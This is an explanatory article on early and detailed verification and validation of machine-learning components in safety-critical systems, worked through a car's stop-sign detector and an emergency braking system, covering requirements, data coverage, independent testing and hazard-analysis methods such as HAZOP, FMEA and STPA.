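# Early and detailed verification and validation in machine-learning safety assurance

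## What do early and detailed verification and validation mean?

Engineers use verification and validation to decide whether a system is fit to use. Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether the system and the requirements themselves serve the intended use safely. Both are long-standing practice in aviation, railways and nuclear power. Engineers now also apply them to software that has learned its behaviour from examples, such as programs that interpret a car's camera images or read X-rays. They check such software many times. Early checks are quick and partial, and help engineers find problems while the design can still change. Detailed checks are planned, independent and documented, and engineers carry them out on a fixed version of the software to support a claim that it is safe.

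### The terms, with a stop sign as the example

Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to brake for stop signs. A camera feeds images to a trained model, the model reports any stop sign in view, and a conventional program controls the brakes. The trained model and its immediate processing are the machine-learning component, and the car is the system.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Here it might be public roads in one country, by day or night, dry or wet, at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but never in snow. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is a car approaching a stop sign without braking, and the harm would be the collision. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report from the US National Academies, treats safety as a matter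 of degree. In its account, no system has zero risk, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting.

Engineers derive a safety requirement from the hazard. The requirement is a testable statement of what the component must do to keep the risk acceptable. A first attempt might require the component to report at least 999 of every 1,000 unobstructed stop signs before the car comes within 50 metres of them. To verify the component, a test team drives it past a great many signs and counts the misses.

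Validation would check whether 50 metres is enough. A car's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 80 kilometres an hour, or about 22 metres per second, a car that slows at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road stops in about 35 metres. On a wet road, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 62 metres. A half-second delay before the brakes engage adds another 11. So the component could meet its requirement and the car would still run through stop signs in the rain. The requirement should have been about 75 metres, and testing against the 50-metre figure would not have exposed the error.

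The purpose of verification and validation is assurance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk while it operates within its defined scope. Engineers usually set out those grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. The defined scope matters because evidence gathered for dry and wet roads no longer supports much confidence if an owner takes the car out in snow.

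### The "validation set" is something else

Machine-learning developers use the word "validation" in their own sense, which causes confusion. They commonly hold back part of their data as a "validation set", score candidate models on it during training, and use the scores to choose a model and adjust the settings of the training algorithm. *Implementing requirements using ML*, guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson from the University of York and the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguishes this frequent evaluation by the development team, done for tuning, from validation in software engineering, which is an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users' needs.

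The carmaker's developers might keep 5,000 photographs of road signs for this purpose and pick the model with the fewest misses. This does not test whether 50 metres is far enough. The developers also cannot use the same photographs later for independent verification, because the photographs have already influenced their choice of model. It is clearer to call these photographs internal test data and to reserve the name verification data for photographs the developers never see.

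Regulators also face this ambiguity. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, asks manufacturers not to use "validation" for training and tuning when they apply to sell a product. The agency classes those activities as "development", along with what the AI community often calls internal testing. It keeps the definition of validation in US device regulations, which requires confirmation, with objective evidence, that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". Under this definition, measuring "validation accuracy" in the machine-learning sense is part of development and does not count as validation.

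### Four scales

Early and detailed checks differ by degree, on four scales.

| Scale | Early end | Detailed end |
|---|---|---|
| What exists to check | A sketch, a draft requirement, a sample of photographs, a rough model | A fixed version of the model, installed in the car |
| Purpose | Finding faults and steering the design | Supporting a claim about safety |
| Independence | The developers themselves, or a colleague | A separate team with its own data |
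| Strength of evidence | Enough to decide what to do next | Enough to meet a stated bar that reflects the risk |

The reason to start early is mainly cost. The National Academies describe the aim as catching errors as early as possible, since an error found late costs far more to fix than one found while the requirements are still being analysed. Correcting a requirement from 50 metres to 75 takes a minute on paper, but after a year of collecting data with signs photographed at close range, it may mean collecting much of the data again. Safety engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm, implementation at the point, and verification and validation up the right arm. This diagram can give the wrong impression that checking starts only after implementation.

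A small check can be useful for finding faults and still give almost no support for a claim of safety. If an engineer shows a rough model twenty photographs of stop signs and it misses three, the engineer has learned something useful, and it hardly matters how carefully anyone chose the photographs. The engineer would learn much less from twenty successes, because a model that misses one sign in ten would get through twenty unrelated photographs without a miss about 12 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 20).

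The National Academies keep the old rule that the verification and validation team should be separate from the people who write the requirements and build the component. They extend the rule to data, so the team should also set its own requirements for data collection. In the example, if one team gathers both the training and verification photographs and never drives at dawn, both collections will lack images with low sun, and the test will not reveal the gap. Ashmore and colleagues add that verification data may include deliberately chosen cases that would be out of place in training. The National Academies also suggest having several teams draft requirements separately and treating good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Such agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks when the teams share the same training and habits.

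A claim needs stronger evidence when the consequences of its being wrong are worse. Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with safe behaviour when equipment fails, uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4 to grade how strong the evidence must be. In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights at a junction could require level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4. A higher level typically brings more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation. A detailed check of a low-risk component can therefore be much less demanding than one of a high-risk component.

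"Early" and "detailed" do not appear to be a formal pair in any standard, though this is safer to say of recent documents on AI than of older general standards with extensive vocabularies, such as IEEE 1012 on verification and validation or ISO 26262 on road vehicles. ISO/IEC (2025), in the technical specification TS 42119-2 on testing AI systems, organise the subject by life cycle, risk, test level and test type. The pair is also missing from the definitions in the defence framework and in the draft of 42119-3, the companion specification on verification and validation. The recent documents do draw the same distinction, but under different names and by different criteria. FDA separates development from validation, largely by whether the data helped to shape the model. Kapusta and colleagues distinguish by purpose, contrasting exploratory assessments with later ones that evaluate safety.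 The V-model distinguishes by what exists at each stage. "Early" and "detailed" are convenient labels for all these versions of the distinction.

### Timing and depth are separate

The four scales usually change together, because a project has more to check, more money committed and more people watching as it nears release. But they can also change separately, and the word "early" can mislead here because it describes when the checking happens, not how detailed it is.

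A rigorous proof can come before there is any model to test. The carmaker's engineers could use the braking formula and a description of the brake program to prove that the car will always stop in time from any speed up to 80 kilometres an hour if the report of a sign arrives 75 metres out, the delay is at most half a second and the road allows a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared. Such a proof is the deepest kind of evidence, and it requires no photographs. But it doesn't show whether the report will arrive, which depends on the machine-learning component.

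Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design or program has a stated property, generally fit this pattern. The draft standard ISO/IEC 42119-3 (2025) allows for them early in a project and throughout it, but allows for simulation only after a prototype exists. Ashmore and colleagues describe formally verifying properties of the trained model, such as robustness, before it is integrated into the larger system. For large models, this is still more a goal than a routine practice. The National Academies, covering work through the end of 2024, found that researchers were comparing the leading proof techniques on small image collections, and judged those techniques orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use.

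Late checks can also be shallow. For example, a carmaker might drive the finished car for twenty minutes on a dry afternoon the day before launch. This would confirm that the camera is plugged in, but little else. People may trust such a test more than its content justifies because it uses finished hardware and takes place close to launch.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

In conventional engineering, engineers write the requirements first, and programmers then write code to meet them. A reviewer can check which requirement each part of the code serves. The National Academies argue that for a learned component, the specification "is a set of training examples". For example, nobody knows how to describe a stop sign as an arrangement of pixels, so developers supply labelled photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model to reduce its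 errors on them.

The National Academies ask for written requirements in addition to the examples. If the examples alone were the specification, a model that reproduced a wrong label would conform to it, and verification would not catch the error. The higher-level requirements set the performance needed in each scenario in the operating domain, such as a wet road at night. The lower-level ones set how many examples the data must contain and along which dimensions they must vary. Engineers can then verify a collection of photographs against its data requirements before they train anything. They can also train on a first batch, plot accuracy against the amount of data, and estimate from the curve how much more they need.

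The specification remains incomplete, since no one can photograph every sign in every light. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two training examples will produce a response between theirs. But "between" is hard to define because, as the National Academies point out, every image is quite far from every other when measured in raw pixels. This also makes it difficult to say what a data set covers. Reviewers can't find the gaps by inspecting the model, because the internals of a large network are too hard to interpret. Verification therefore has to rely on testing far more than it would for ordinary code.

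Tests also have to target the weaknesses that training is likely to leave. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common cases over rare ones. If wet nights account for 2 per cent of the photographs, a model that misses half of the signs in those photographs and no others still scores 99 per cent. A model can also learn the wrong cue. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. They therefore want engineers to measure performance in each scenario and to check separately for accidental correlations.

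A National Academies report compares the 97.0 per cent accuracy of a leading vision algorithm on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with an error rate of one in a billion, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The algorithm's error rate is thirty million times that baseline. The ratio is only a rough gauge, since benchmark accuracy is measured per picture while engineers often state failure rates per hour of operation, but most corrections would still leave a large gap. The report concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone and that the design of the whole system must do so. A carmaker might add a map of known stop signs, for example, or have the car slow down whenever the model is unsure. Even a detailed check of the model alone is therefore only part of assessing whether the system is safe.

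The term "operating domain" is also used inconsistently. The summary of the report describes it as the domain covered by the training data, while the National Academies' chapter on engineering lists training data that fails to cover the operating domain as a cause of error. Only the second usage helps a safety engineer, because if the data defined the domain, the data could never have gaps. If the carmaker has promised that the car will work on wet roads at night, those conditions are part of the operating domain even if the training photographs include too few of them.

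Some important things cannot be checked before release. A car on public roads will meet things that no one anticipated, so the National Academies want each learned component to have a detector that raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. Engineers can test the detector only on unfamiliar inputs they have already thought of or collected, and the results hold only if future ones are similar. According to the Academies' report, this assumption cannot be tested until the system is in use. The report's remedy is for operators to keep finding novel inputs in the field, collecting data on them and retraining the component. Each retraining produces a new version that the earlier detailed evidence did not cover.

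## What is checked at each stage of building a machine-learning component?

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the building of a machine-learning component into four stages, each of which gives engineers something new to check. In data management, a team collects and labels images. In model learning, developers train models and choose one. In model verification, independent testers try the chosen model on images the developers have not seen. In model deployment, engineers install the model in a system and monitor it in use. Requirements come before these stages, because engineers derive them from what the whole system has to do.

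In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) to illustrate an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The worked example follows a stop-sign detector from its safety requirements to its independent verification. Its numbers are specific enough to test, but it describes a single pass through the stages and reports no trials of a finished car, so it does not prove that the method works.

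### Requirements

Hawkins's component receives frames from a video camera, draws a box around each road sign and labels it. Other software combines its output with data from other sensors and decides when to brake. The car's safety engineers first work out how many stop signs the car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles of driving. From that figure and the number of frames the braking software needs before it acts, they derive three safety requirements for the component. When a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the component must detect it in 95 per cent of frames. In 99 per cent of frames, it must not report a stop sign that is not there. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

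Safety engineers and road experts can review all three on paper before anyone has trained a model. They would find a good deal, including that the 80-metre requirement is valid only below a certain speed. Hawkins explains that the distance depends on the car's top speed and on its braking in bad conditions, but gives no figure for either. On the wet road of the earlier example, 80 metres is enough up to about 84 kilometres an hour. At 60 miles an hour (about 97 kilometres an hour), the usual limit on rural single-carriageway roads in Britain, the car would need about 103 metres. The engineers should therefore write a maximum speed into the operating domain.

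The 95 per cent is a rate per frame, but the hazard is missing a sign altogether. A car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers 80 metres in 3.6 seconds, during which a camera running at 25 frames a second takes 90 pictures. A faded sign or a low sun tends to spoil every frame of the approach. If misses were random instead, the chance that any ten given frames would all miss the sign would be about one in ten trillion, and 95 per cent would be ample. But a component that detects 95 signs out of 100 in every frame and never detects the other five also scores 95 per cent, and unless something else in the car catches the error, the car will run one stop sign in twenty. The engineers therefore also need a limit on the share of signs missed entirely, which they could derive from the original figure for misses per 1,000 miles.

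The requirement on false detections could mean that the component must report nothing in more than 99 per cent of frames without a sign, or that it must not report an absent sign with more than 99 per cent confidence. On the second reading, a component could constantly report absent signs at 98 per cent confidence and still comply. The first reading makes more sense, but it still allows a false alarm in one frame out of 100, or one every four seconds at 25 frames a second. The braking software would have to wait for consistent detections across several frames before acting, which uses up some of the 80 metres.

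### One score for three requirements

Developers need a target they can compute from labelled images, so Hawkins replaces the three requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 for stop signs. To calculate it, engineers first count a box as a detection if the detector's confidence in it is above a chosen threshold. A detection is correct if its label is right and the box overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5.

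Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r, or AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr, so a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the mean of AP over the sign classes.

A detector can pass on this score and fail any of the three requirements:

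- **Missed signs.** A detector that finds 92 per cent of stop signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.92. It passes, but falls short of 95 per cent. Average precision can never exceed the highest recall the detector reaches, so a score of 0.90 guarantees a recall of only 90 per cent, and only at the most permissive threshold.
- **False alarms.** Suppose a test has 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without. The detector finds every sign and raises 30 false alarms in the empty frames. Its precision is 97 per cent and its average precision, as engineers usually calculate it, is at least 0.97. Its false-alarm rate is 3 per cent, three times the limit.
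- **Position.** Suppose a sign 80 metres away is 10 pixels wide and the detector draws a box 11 pixels wide around it. The overlap is 0.83, comfortably above 0.5. But if the car judges distance by apparent size, it will place the sign about 73 metres away, an error of 7 metres where the requirement allows 1.2.

Hawkins recognises that engineers must justify the 0.90, and asks them to show that a box that fails on overlap also fails on distance. For safety they need to show the converse, that every box that fails on distance also fails on overlap, but the box in the example above fails on distance and passes on overlap.

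Averaging over classes would hide even more. If a team applied the 0.90 threshold to the average across all 43 classes in Hawkins's data, a model could pass with 0.92 on 42 classes and 0.10 on stop signs. A composite score is useful for ranking many candidate models, but Ashmore and colleagues warn that aggregate measures are inadequate for evaluation in all but the simplest cases. It would be safer to test the three requirements separately.

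### Data

The 0.90 figure must hold across a table of conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each. Hawkins requires images of every viable combination and wants the conditions represented for all classes of sign. The table allows 4×4×4×3×3×3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes. The data set has about 52,000 images, too few to cover the whole table even with one image for each combination in each class.

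This comparison is somewhat unfair. Some combinations, such as strong sun glare in the dark, are not viable. The team also removes signs that Britain does not use, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, and adds synthetic images where real images of heavy rain are scarce. If half the combinations were viable and no classes were removed or merged, there would be 37,152 cases, with an average of 1.4 images each. But most images would show ordinary conditions, because real weather is not evenly distributed. Even stop signs alone, if their class were of average size, would have only about 1,200 images for up to 1,728 combinations.

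Software testers often cover every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Hawkins's table contains only 183 such pairs, which 52,000 images could plausibly cover. But covering every pair does not guarantee covering combinations of three, such as fog, an obscured sign and low light, which is one of the difficult cases that experts later add to the verification data. It is also unclear how much coverage is enough. Ashmore and colleagues could not recommend a threshold in 2019 because they found that nobody had shown what a given level of coverage gains in practice.

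The data are also less varied than the number of images suggests. Hawkins does not name their source, but the figures closely match a public collection of 51,840 images of German signs in 43 classes, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer*. They drove past each sign once and kept 30 frames of it, so the collection shows 1,728 physical signs (coincidentally the number of combinations in the table), or about 40 per class. The 30 frames differ in distance and angle but share the same weather. They also recorded only in daytime, so if this is Hawkins's source, it has no real images for the "dark" row of the table.

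These images are also close crops around single signs, so they can train a model to name a sign but not to find one in a street scene, which Hawkins's component must do too. The separate collection for that task, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has 900 images.

### Three data sets and who may see them

Hawkins uses three sets of data: development data for training, internal test data for the developers, and verification data from people outside the development team. The internal test data is 20 per cent of the images in each class.

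If the team picks the 20 per cent by drawing individual images, and each sign has 30 frames, the chance that a given sign has no frame in the internal test data is 0.8 to the power of 30, or about 0.1 per cent. Almost every sign would appear on both sides of the split, and a model could score well by remembering particular signs and their backgrounds. Stallkamp and colleagues avoid this by keeping all frames of a physical sign in the same set. Hawkins does not mention the precaution, but a reviewer can check for it in an afternoon from the file names.

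The data team also checks the images against written requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Ashmore and colleagues use the same four headings, and treat relevance as validation and the other three as verification. Accuracy is the simplest to check. Hawkins's labelling staff are trained, particularly to draw the box around the whole of a partly hidden sign, and someone then inspects a random sample of their boxes.

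Relevance depends on two assumptions, the first of which concerns the camera. The car will carry a different camera from the one that took the images, and Hawkins accepts the difference because the two have comparable performance and the same resolution. But the images also depend on the lens, the mounting height and the image processing, and Hawkins's own data requirement mentions the camera's position.

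The other assumption is that German roads can stand in for British ones. Hawkins's team removes German signs that are not used in Britain, which gets rid of irrelevant images but doesn't add the British signs that Germany lacks. Under the balance requirement, the data must contain equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, but it would contain no images of a sign that appears only in Britain. Ashmore and colleagues use nearly the same case as their example of irrelevant data, a collection of only German signs for a system meant for British roads. The assumption is more reasonable for the stop sign, since both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. But British drivers keep to the left, so the signs will tend to appear on the other side of the image.

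Recent tests suggest that the effect of a change of country is hard to predict. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million sign images from around the world. They repeatedly trained models on all regions but one, then tested them on a data set from the region left out. ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, correctly named 95.1 per cent of signs in the Belgian data and 84.6 per cent in the Polish data. CLIP, a model that had learned from images paired with text, correctly named 96.2 per cent and 97.2 per cent respectively. Some of the variation may come from differences in image quality between the collections. A model trained only on German signs might do worse, because the training data in these tests came from many countries. None of the ten test collections was specifically British.

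Zhao and colleagues also found that every model they tested was less accurate on signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels than on the full test set. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell from 92.6 per cent to 87.7 per cent. This is a concern because small signs are mostly distant ones, and a car must recognise a sign from far enough away to stop in time. These tests also used cropped signs, so they don't measure how often a detector would miss a small sign.

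Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps. *Synset Signset Germany*, released in December 2025, has 105,500 computer-generated images, 500 for each of 211 German signs. Hawkins's team uses a simple formula to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, and it inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images. A generated image of rain can look convincing to an inspector and still differ from real rain in ways that affect a model. If the verification team later uses the same tools, its test images will have the same flaws.

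### Training and choosing a model

Hawkins's developers start from a network previously trained for an autonomous truck, which saves time and computation. They adapt it to the new data, train many candidates, and keep those that reach 0.90 across the table of conditions on the internal test data. They then choose one with a good trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. A development log records each decision and the reason for it.

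The log is important because several of these decisions involve judgement. Hawkins calls the chosen model Pareto optimal, meaning no other candidate is better on one kind of error without being worse on the other. There are usually several such models. One might miss 3 per cent of signs and raise false alarms in 1 per cent of empty frames, while another has a rate of 2 per cent for both errors. Choosing between them requires deciding whether a missed stop sign is worse than needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. Safety engineers should make that choice with the developers.

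The truck's network relies on the assumption that the truck's driving scenes are similar enough to the car's. Hawkins judges that they are, but a truck's camera may sit much higher than a car's. Ashmore and colleagues also warn that reusing a trained model can carry its faults into the new one.

The developers do the checking at this stage, on data they have used repeatedly, so the chosen model's score tends to overstate its performance. They also learn little about conditions missing from the internal test data. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model chosen for its accuracy on clear images can do worse than others in haze. The study trained six models to recognise German speed-limit signs. Of the four simpler models, the most accurate on clear images deteriorated so quickly that others overtook it with even a small amount of haze. Of the two best models overall,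 3A was slightly more accurate on clear images (98.8 per cent against 98.4), but 3B was more accurate in very thick haze.

### Independent verification

In Hawkins, the verification team adds images from the extremes of the condition table and images of combinations of conditions that experts know are hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems. These images make the test better at finding faults, but the average score no longer estimates performance on an ordinary journey. The team therefore needs to report results for each condition separately or weight them by how often each condition occurs.

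Hawkins's main result concerns fog. The selected model keeps its mean average precision at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. The test comes from Paterson and colleagues, who blend each pixel of an image with a uniform fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × fog colour

The image is clear at ε = 0 and a solid block of colour at ε = 1, so the model meets its target until the image is half fog. But ε is only a proxy for fog density, and Hawkins does not match its values to the "low", "medium" and "high" fog in the condition table.

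Haze levels can be roughly converted to visibility with a standard approximation, in which the share of light that gets through fog falls exponentially with distance. A haze level of 0.5 for a sign 80 metres away corresponds to a visibility of about 450 metres, which is fairly thin fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the level for the same sign is about 0.96, and it drops to 0.5 only when the car is within about 18 metres of the sign. A car that had not slowed down could not stop in that distance. If "high" fog means visibility near 100 metres, the result does not show that the model meets its requirement.

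Hawkins also wants the model to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but gives no measurement of human drivers. The curve is in some doubt as well, because Hawkins calls the selected model "Model 3b", the name Paterson and colleagues give to one of their speed-sign models. But that model recognises seven speed limits in small cropped images, has no class for stop signs, and is scored on accuracy instead of mean average precision. Hawkins may have adapted the earlier result as an illustration. Either way, the 0.5 is best read as an example of the kind of evidence a verification team would produce.

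The method can look for the failure point by testing or by proof. In testing, the software tries one haze level at a time, halving the search interval to find a point where the model starts to fail. This is quick but assumes that a model that works at one level also works at all lower levels. A formal proof covers every level up to a limit. Proof is much slower, so Paterson and colleagues ran it only on their smallest models, using 30 images for each. On the speed signs, the two methods agreed for all 30 images. In a second experiment with everyday objects, testing put one image's failure point at 0.365, but the proof tool showed that the model had already failed at 0.072 and recovered before failing again.

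### Integration and operation

The worked example stops at the component. Hawkins lists an integrated system and a validation report among the products of the process but illustrates neither, so the example omits the stage at which several of the earlier assumptions are checked in the real car.

The parts can also interact in ways that no component test reveals. In Hawkins's design, a pre-processing step rejects frames that are too dark or noisy before they reach the component. If, in heavy rain, this step rejects 20 per cent of frames and the component detects the stop sign in 95 per cent of the rest, the component appears to meet its requirement, but the car detects the sign in only 76 per cent of frames.

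In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) set out a sequence of tests. Engineers test the system on simulated data, adapt it to the real world and test it again on real recordings. They then install it in a vehicle for silent testing, in which it processes live images but does not control the vehicle. Next they let it drive on a closed test track, and finally on public roads.

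For the stop-sign detector, silent testing is probably the most useful of these steps. A human driver controls the brakes while the component only logs the signs it detects. A software trigger can save the cases where the driver stopped but the component reported nothing, so nobody has to label every frame. According to Ullrich and colleagues, Tesla has built more than 200 such triggers to find errors in its networks. Silent testing cannot show what happens once the car itself brakes, so the track tests are still useful.

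| Assumption in the use case | Hawkins's support for it | A later check |
|---|---|---|
| The car's camera gives similar images | Comparable performance, same resolution | Record the same signs with the installed camera |
| German roads can stand in for British ones | Removal of signs that Britain does not use | Silent testing in Britain, with results for each class of sign |
| The truck's network suits a car | Similar driving scenes | Compare it with a network trained from scratch |
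| Synthetic rain and glare are realistic | Inspection of a random sample | Compare scores on real and synthetic images |
| Haze represents fog | A formula for uniform haze | Drive past signs in fog of measured visibility |

Some checking has to continue for as long as the car is in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs while a system is running. They use traffic signs to distinguish several causes of problems. A car built for Europe could encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating domain, or a rare European sign, which is inside the domain but may have appeared in too few images for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of the training settings the developers chose.

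Some of these cases are harder to detect than others. The pre-processing step in the stop-sign example can catch a failing camera, but a sharp picture of an unknown sign would pass. A detector that compares new images with the training data might flag the unknown sign, but it would probably not flag a familiar sign that the model had failed to learn, because the image looks normal. Catching that error requires another source of information, such as a map of known stop signs.

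Conditions can also change after release. Hodge and colleagues mention fog heavier than the designers expected and cameras that begin to produce blurred images. They want engineers to plan the system's immediate response to an alarm, how to assess the alarm's importance and how to fix its cause. For the car, the immediate response might be to slow down or hand control to the driver.

### Why the stages form loops

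The cause of a failed check may lie several stages back. Suppose the detector misses stop signs half hidden by leaves when the sun is low. Ullrich and colleagues suggest tracing such a failure through the documents. If the data plan called for images of this kind but the team collected too few, it needs to collect more. If the description of the operating domain includes the condition but the data plan omits it, the team has to correct the plan first. If nobody thought of the condition, the team has to go back and add it to the domain description. The fault may also lie in the model rather than the data, in which case the developers need to reconsider the model's design or training.

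In Ullrich and colleagues' proposed version of the V-model, the right arm of the V leads back to the left. Engineers monitor the system in use, revise the operating domain based on what they find, and work through the V again. Ullrich and colleagues state that following this process does not by itself make a system safe. Engineers still have to set acceptance criteria for each test and argue that the criteria are strict enough.

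If the developers go back to an earlier stage and retrain the model, the verification team has to repeat at least some of its tests, replacing any images the developers have studied with new ones.

Hawkins expects a real project to repeat every stage many times, and notes that the team may change the requirement instead of the model. If the detector doesn't work well enough in thick fog, the carmaker could restrict the car to thinner fog. The car would then need a reliable way to measure the fog's thickness, and the engineers would have to write requirements for that too.

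## What can a lightweight hazard analysis find before there is a finished model?

Engineers can start looking for hazards as soon as someone has described what a system should do. They need a sketch of the system, a few people who know it from different perspectives, and a procedure that helps them find failures they would otherwise miss. In the stop-sign example, a review on paper was enough to show that a distance requirement held only below a certain speed, and hazard analysis makes that kind of review systematic.

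Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example for a lightweight hazard analysis because researchers have analysed it several times. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version based on patents and published designs. Radar and a camera detect an object ahead, and a collision controller estimates the chance of a crash and warns the driver. If the driver does not respond, a brake controller applies the brakes and another controller cuts the engine's torque. The design treats object detection as a single component. Suppose that component will be a machine-learning model that nobody has trained yet.

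### Four methods on one braking function

| Method | What the analysts need | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | A description of the function and its operating domain | Hazards ranked by severity, with first safety requirements |
| Guide-word analysis (HAZOP) | A diagram of the parts and what passes between them | Deviations, with causes, consequences, safeguards and actions |
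| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of components and the job of each | Failure modes with priority scores |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback | Unsafe commands, their causes and constraints to prevent them |

In a preliminary hazard analysis, the analysts describe what the function does, consider how it could go wrong in each part of the operating domain, and rank the possible harm. An emergency braking system can fail to brake for an obstacle, or it can brake hard for nothing. A team focused on preventing collisions can easily neglect needless braking and the rear-end collisions it can cause. This matters for training because developers thinking only of missed obstacles would push the model towards reporting anything that might be one, which would make needless braking more common. The project therefore needs a limit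 on false braking as well as on missed obstacles.

Ranking by severity alone does not narrow the list much. In both of Sulaman and colleagues' analyses, about 70 per cent of the entries fell into the top severity classes, because most faults in a braking system could end in a crash. Analysts therefore often also consider how frequently the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the harm.

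A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, goes into more detail. The chemical industry developed it for its plants in the 1970s. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, the team divides the system into nodes, each an operational function, and gives each node attributes. The team then combines the attributes with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "early" to imagine deviations from the intended design.

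One node in the braking system reports the distance to an obstacle. "More" distance would mean that the model places a car farther away than it is, perhaps because the car is unusually small. "As well as" could mean that the model detects both a real car and its reflection in a wet road. "Late" would mean that the report is delayed. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared and would only just have stopped in time, a delay of 0.3 seconds means it hits the obstacle at more than 25 kilometres an hour. The team should therefore set a limit on the delay between image and report before developers choose a model, because larger models usually take longer to run.

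Guide words need to be chosen carefully. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the findings become questionable when there are too many or too few guide words, or when the boundary of the study is vague. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the standard set has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, offers a method for choosing suitable ones for perception.

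In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with each component, ask how it could fail, and trace the cause and the effect on the whole car. In Sulaman and colleagues' version, they also score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. One of the highest numbers is for the handover from automatic to manual braking. If a driver presses the pedal during automatic braking, a software defect might keep the car from responding properly. This failure scores 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125, so the handover should be among the first things to test.

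The priority numbers can mislead, as Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who imitates a sensor gets the top severity score of 5 but a priority number of only 15, because the analyst thought the attack very unlikely. A failed warning display, with a severity of 3, gets 18. Their definition of the detection scale is also backwards, since it would give higher priority to faults that the tests would almost certainly catch. Their worked example uses the scale in the opposite, more sensible direction.

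Faulty output from the radar and camera also scores only 18, partly because the analyst expected existing checks to catch it. That expectation may be reasonable for a broken sensor, but it would be optimistic for a trained model that misses certain kinds of vehicle.

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Analysts draw the controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. For each command, they consider what would happen if the controller did not send it, sent it incorrectly, sent it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. They then look for causes. Sulaman and colleagues identified 14 commands and signals that could go wrong in these ways, and 22 hazards.

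In one of the 22, the collision controller triggers the brakes unnecessarily because its internal picture of the situation is wrong. For example, if the trained model misclassifies a bridge as a stationary lorry, the brake controller will brake as designed. One possible constraint is to require a second image to confirm the obstacle before the car brakes fully. But waiting for that image adds delay, which the HAZOP team has just limited. The engineers can resolve this conflict while both requirements exist only in a table.

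### Analysing the training process

Many of a trained model's faults begin in the process that produces it, which an FMEA of the car's parts does not cover. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, address this process in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. They adapt process FMEA, which manufacturers use to examine each step in making a product, to the making of a model. They divide this work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the model in use, and list 37 potential failures with possible remedies.

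Some of these failures apply directly to the braking example. Slow data collection can leave a model with images from the wrong season. If the team photographs traffic only from May to September, the training images will contain no snow. The remedy is to specify season, place, time of day and weather when requesting the data. Another failure is testing the model on data derived from the training data, which gives false confidence. The remedy is to collect an independent test set. The team can decide on both remedies before it has any images.

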